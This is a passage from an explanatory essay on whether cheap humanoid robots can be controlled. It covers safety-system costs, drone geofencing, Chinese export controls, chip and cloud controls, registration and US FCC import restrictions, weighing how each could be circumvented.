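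Suppliers like these have made precise steel parts cheap before, so it seems likely that companies will sell a humanoid that can lift an adult for the price of a small car. It is less certain that dozens of sellers will offer strong, interchangeable joints. Whether they do matters more for controlling robots than the price does, because a government can inspect ten joint factories but not ten thousand workshops.

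### A safety system that costs as much as the robot

A single safety-rated laser scanner often costs roughly $3,000. A much simpler system, which only cuts the power, needs an emergency stop button, a safety relay and two small contactors. Together these cost perhaps $300 at single-unit prices, though catalogue prices for all this equipment vary widely.

| Robot | Price | $3,000 system adds | $300 power cut adds |
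|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm (assumed price) | $100,000 | 3% | 0.3% |
| NEO (1X) | $20,000 | 15% | 1.5% |
| T1 (Astribot) | $13,200 | 23% | 2% |
| AGILOped, parts only | $6,380 | 47% | 5% |
| R1 (Unitree) | $4,400 | 68% | 7% |
| Bumi (Noetix) | $1,470 | 204% | 20% |

Hardly anyone will pay an extra 68 percent for a scanner, and a maker that adds one will lose customers to a maker that doesn't. Buyers are more likely to accept an extra 7 percent for a power cut. Cutting power also suits a light robot better than a heavy one, because a light robot releases less energy when it falls. A 14.5 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 45 cm releases only about 64 J. Pressure to keep prices low is therefore much more likely to make makers leave out the sensors that detect people than the stop circuit.

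Large production runs spread the fixed cost of safety over more robots. A maker that spends $2 million on designing and certifying a safety function has to add $10,000 to each robot if it sells 200, but only $100 if it sells 20,000. Safety-rated scanners are expensive partly because factories buy few of them, so large orders from robot makers could lower their price too. Some makers also earn enough per robot to cover the cost. A $3,000 system would have taken about a fifth of Unitree's average margin in 2025, which the company could have afforded on a typical robot, though surely not on an R1.

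The work at the customer's site has no such economies of scale. When a factory buys an arm, a specialist company called an integrator measures its reach and stopping time, places the sensors and documents the risks. Three days of this work at $1,000 a day would add $3,000 to the price. A family or restaurant that has just paid $4,400 for a robot will not pay for this work, so any protection must come with the robot.

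The owner can then remove that protection. An employee who bypasses an interlock breaks the employer's rules and may lose the job, but nobody supervises an owner at home. The owner can cut the cable to the emergency stop, swap a small motor for a larger one or install software that someone else has altered. Most owners never will, but the number who do will grow with the number of robots, and the people around a modified robot are no safer because other robots are unmodified.

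### What happened with small drones

Small drones went through this change about ten years earlier. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, used software called geofencing to limit where its drones could fly, and announced an updated version in November 2015. The drone compares its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warns the pilot through an app and will not enter restricted airspace (Fortune, 2015). Because DJI sold so many of the world's drones, its default setting kept most careless pilots away from airports. People who wanted to fly there used altered software or built their own drones.

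DJI gave up the limit voluntarily. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) reports that from 13 January 2025, pilots in the United States received a warning where the drone would previously not have flown. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) quotes the company describing this as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators." DJI also argued that regulators now had other ways to find and punish offenders. Four days before the change, a hobby drone had hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles.

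Heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* raises the possibility that American import restrictions had made DJI unwilling to keep helping protect US airspace. But DJI had made the same change in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium a year earlier, which suggests that the trade dispute was not the main reason. Whatever the motive, a safeguard that covered most drones had depended on one company's goodwill, and no law required the company to keep it.

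Registration has partly replaced control of the hardware. US law requires owners to register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, and since 2023 most registered drones have had to broadcast an identity number and their position under a system called Remote ID. The police can then find the pilot of an ordinary drone that strays over a stadium, but a pilot who plans an attack can build a drone without the transmitter.

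The war in Ukraine has set cheap drones against expensive defences. According to commonly cited estimates, a small attack drone flown by a pilot wearing a video headset costs about $500, and a long-range Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot missile, which can shoot down a Shahed, costs about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much as its target. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, so shooting down a Shahed can now cost less than building one. Small drones have been harder to stop. Jamming works against those controlled by radio, but attackers can steer them through a thin optical fibre instead, and soldiers have resorted to shotguns and to nets hung over roads.

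Humanoids are much easier to stop than attack drones, which can fly over walls at 100 km/h or more. The example humanoid walks at 5.4 km/h and cannot get through a locked steel door without tools. It is also heavy, visible and hard to transport unnoticed, and a building can be defended against it without missiles. These limits protect people less at home, where a household robot is already inside and its owner has probably given it a way to open the doors.

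### Motors, gears and magnets

If finished robots are hard to control, a government might restrict their parts instead, and magnets are probably the most effective part to restrict. China makes roughly nine tenths of the world's strong rare-earth magnets, which compact motors need. After China began to require export licences for some of them in April 2025, Musk told investors that this affected Optimus and that Beijing wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used in weapons. Such a shortage slows a company that wants to build a million robots but barely affects someone who needs thirty motors, because e-bikes and drones contain the same kind of magnet.

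In November 2026 China announced export controls on robots themselves, in force from 29 December. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) lists the thresholds. An exporter needs a licence for a legged robot that weighs at least 80 kg with its battery and rated load, runs at 20 km/h or more, or can climb over a 30 cm obstacle, among other criteria. The rules also cover complete joint units that deliver more than 200 N·m of torque and more than 100 N·m per kilogram of their own weight.

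These thresholds show that a law can define a strong robot by its mass and torque, without mentioning its software. But *China nu mai vrea ca unii dintre cei mai avansați roboți* (2026), relaying an Associated Press report, says the controls exempt two-legged robots that users cannot combine into a controlled machine, so most humanoids are not directly affected. The rule on joints covers only joints designed for controlled robots. A company apparently needs no hardware licence to export a humanoid with a 360 N·m leg joint from China, but does need one for a much lighter robot dog that climbs well.

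That fits the stated purpose of controlling machines suited to reconnaissance and bomb disposal, which has little to do with protecting bystanders. The controls on software and know-how are broader, applying to every type of legged robot and including operating systems, training systems and the design of skilful hands. Even so, UBTech told Bloomberg that it expected no direct effect on its business, and The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) quotes Citi analysts who saw no immediate impact on the supply chain.

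China controls the supply of some robot parts but not all of them. Lian Jye Su of Omdia points out in Soha's *Trung Quốc bất ngờ 'giữ nghề'* that the country's makers of conventional robots still depend on components from the United States and elsewhere. The Chinese and US governments can therefore each slow the other's large manufacturers by withholding parts, but they can do little about a workshop that uses printed gears and motors from an online shop.

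### Chips and cloud models

Every humanoid carries a computer, and only a few companies design the fast chips that run large AI models. Such a chip could check a cryptographic signature when it starts and run only approved software. It could also require a new licence every month and stop working without one. The chip designer would hold this control, as would any government that can give it orders. Nvidia would be an obvious candidate, since CBS News reports that in June 2026 it presented a humanoid reference design with a Unitree body.

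Requiring an approved chip is a weak restraint because walking and gripping need little computing power. A learned balance controller can be small enough to run on a cheap general-purpose computer. If the approved chip won't run, the owner can connect a laptop to the motors instead. The robot would no longer understand speech, but it would keep all its strength.

A lock in the joints would be harder to remove. Each joint has its own motor drive, which its maker could design to accept only torque limits signed by the maker. Raising the limits on a robot with 29 joints would then mean replacing up to 29 drives, which takes time and money even if each replacement is simple. The companies that build the joints, today mostly Chinese, would hold this control. No maker is known to sell a humanoid with such a lock as a safety feature.

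Cloud models give their operators a different kind of control. If the robot sends its camera pictures to a data centre and receives a plan in return, the operator can refuse a request, spot a pattern of misuse and close the account. This works well against a customer with bad intentions and no technical skill, but a more skilled one can download an open model and run it on a computer at home. The US government is considering limits on the use of Chinese open models, according to CBS News, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

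A person can also steer the robot by remote control, with no model involved that could refuse a command. A robot controlled by a remote server has a network connection that intruders can use, as the flaws in Unitree's robots showed.

### Sale and registration

Shops could sell small humanoids to anyone but ask buyers of stronger ones for proof of training and insurance, much as many countries require for motorcycles. Each robot would have a serial number on its frame and a registered owner. Online marketplaces and customs offices would do most of the checking, which is practical as long as a few companies make most of the robots.

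Registration does little to prevent accidents, but it helps the police identify the owner of a robot that has hurt someone. It also helps a maker that discovers a dangerous fault reach every owner. If a robot is kept offline, a letter to its registered owner may be the only way to pass on the warning.

People can get around a robot register in the same ways they get around registers of cars and drones. They sell robots second-hand without telling anyone, steal them or build them from parts. A register with many gaps can still cover a family that needs its robot repaired, because that family has no reason to hide it.

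### American import restrictions

The United States restricts imports. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorises nearly all products that emit radio signals, and companies cannot legally import or sell them without its authorisation. On 28 July, the FCC announced in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) that it had added all foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. The FCC does not authorise new models of equipment on that list. The category includes humanoids, robot dogs and self-driving carts, according to the law firm Fenwick (2026), but it covers only mobile machines, not arms bolted to the floor.

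The FCC rule applies to new models from any foreign country, and companies may still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised, so headlines about a ban on Chinese humanoids overstate what has changed so far. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree told investors its main existing products are among the authorised models. The Straits Times notes that the FCC can also withdraw those authorisations.

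Foreign makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption if they submit a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists seven companies that had exemptions by late October. The list includes the makers of a robotic floor cleaner and of automated carts, but not Unitree or AgiBot.

The reasons given for the listing are spying, remote hijacking and dependence on foreign suppliers. Hijacking does endanger people near a robot, but the rule sets no limit on strength and requires no emergency stop. It allows an American humanoid of any weight, even one whose stop button only sends a message to the main computer.

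The rule may even hinder better safeguards on Chinese robots already on sale. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that a previously authorised product must stay identical to the version the FCC approved. Software updates are allowed until at least the start of 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, but hardware changes need a waiver. Unitree would apparently need one to add a hardwired power cut to the G1s it sells in America. Such a request could succeed, since the FCC granted its first waiver for robot hardware in October 2026, allowing Intel to alter the automated vehicles in its factories for one year.

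A separate rule, in force since 13 October, bars new products that contain certain chips and other logic components from companies named on the list, such as Huawei. It covers a robot maker's components only if the list names that company, so an American workshop can still import Chinese motors and gears and assemble its own humanoid. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a narrower bill in July that would stop the US military from using Chinese robots.

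The restrictions protect American makers from cheaper Chinese competitors, so they will probably make humanoids more expensive in the United States. Fewer robots are sold at higher prices, and the maker of a $20,000 robot can spend more on a safety system than the maker of a $4,400 one. The effect outside the United States is likely to be small. Kangyuxiao Li of the research firm Morningstar told CBS News that the ban would not materially slow China's humanoid development.

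### Controlling most robots and controlling every robot

All of these controls reach an ordinary buyer, and a determined one can get around each of them:

| Point of control | Who holds it | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets, gears and joints | Mostly Chinese manufacturers and the Chinese government | Motors from other products, printed gears |
| Onboard chips | A few chip designers and their governments | Connect another computer to the motors |
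| Locked motor drives | Joint makers | Replace the drives |
| Cloud models | The companies that run them | An open model or remote control by a person |
| Sale and registration | Shops, marketplaces and national authorities | Second-hand sale, theft, home building |
| Import restrictions | Customs and the FCC | Existing models, local assembly from imported parts |

How much that matters depends on the goal. Suppose one owner in 20,000 tries to hurt someone with a robot each year. That would mean fewer than one attempt a year with 15,000 humanoids in use, roughly one year's shipments at the 2025 level, and ten a year with 200,000. If controls on sale, chips and software together prevent 95 percent of those ten, about one attempt remains every two years. A road safety agency would consider that an excellent result, but it would not be enough for a plan that requires keeping strong robots from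 every dangerous person.

Default safeguards work even better against accidents, because careless owners rarely bother to remove them. A power cutoff built into every robot by default would protect the people around nearly all of them. For now, few parties would have to agree to such a default. Unitree and AgiBot together shipped about two thirds of the world's humanoids in 2025, and Chinese companies made 97 percent of those shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times. A binding Chinese rule requiring a hardwired stop in every humanoid would therefore cover far more robots than any American import ban. A single rule may not have this reach for long, since every new maker and every improved open design adds robots that it doesn't cover.

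For the few robots that escape every such rule, protection must come from outside the robot. A locked door or a wall works the same way regardless of who built the robot or how its owner has modified it. A school, hospital or station can decide which robots to admit without waiting for an export authority, but it has to pay for the door and for someone to watch it.
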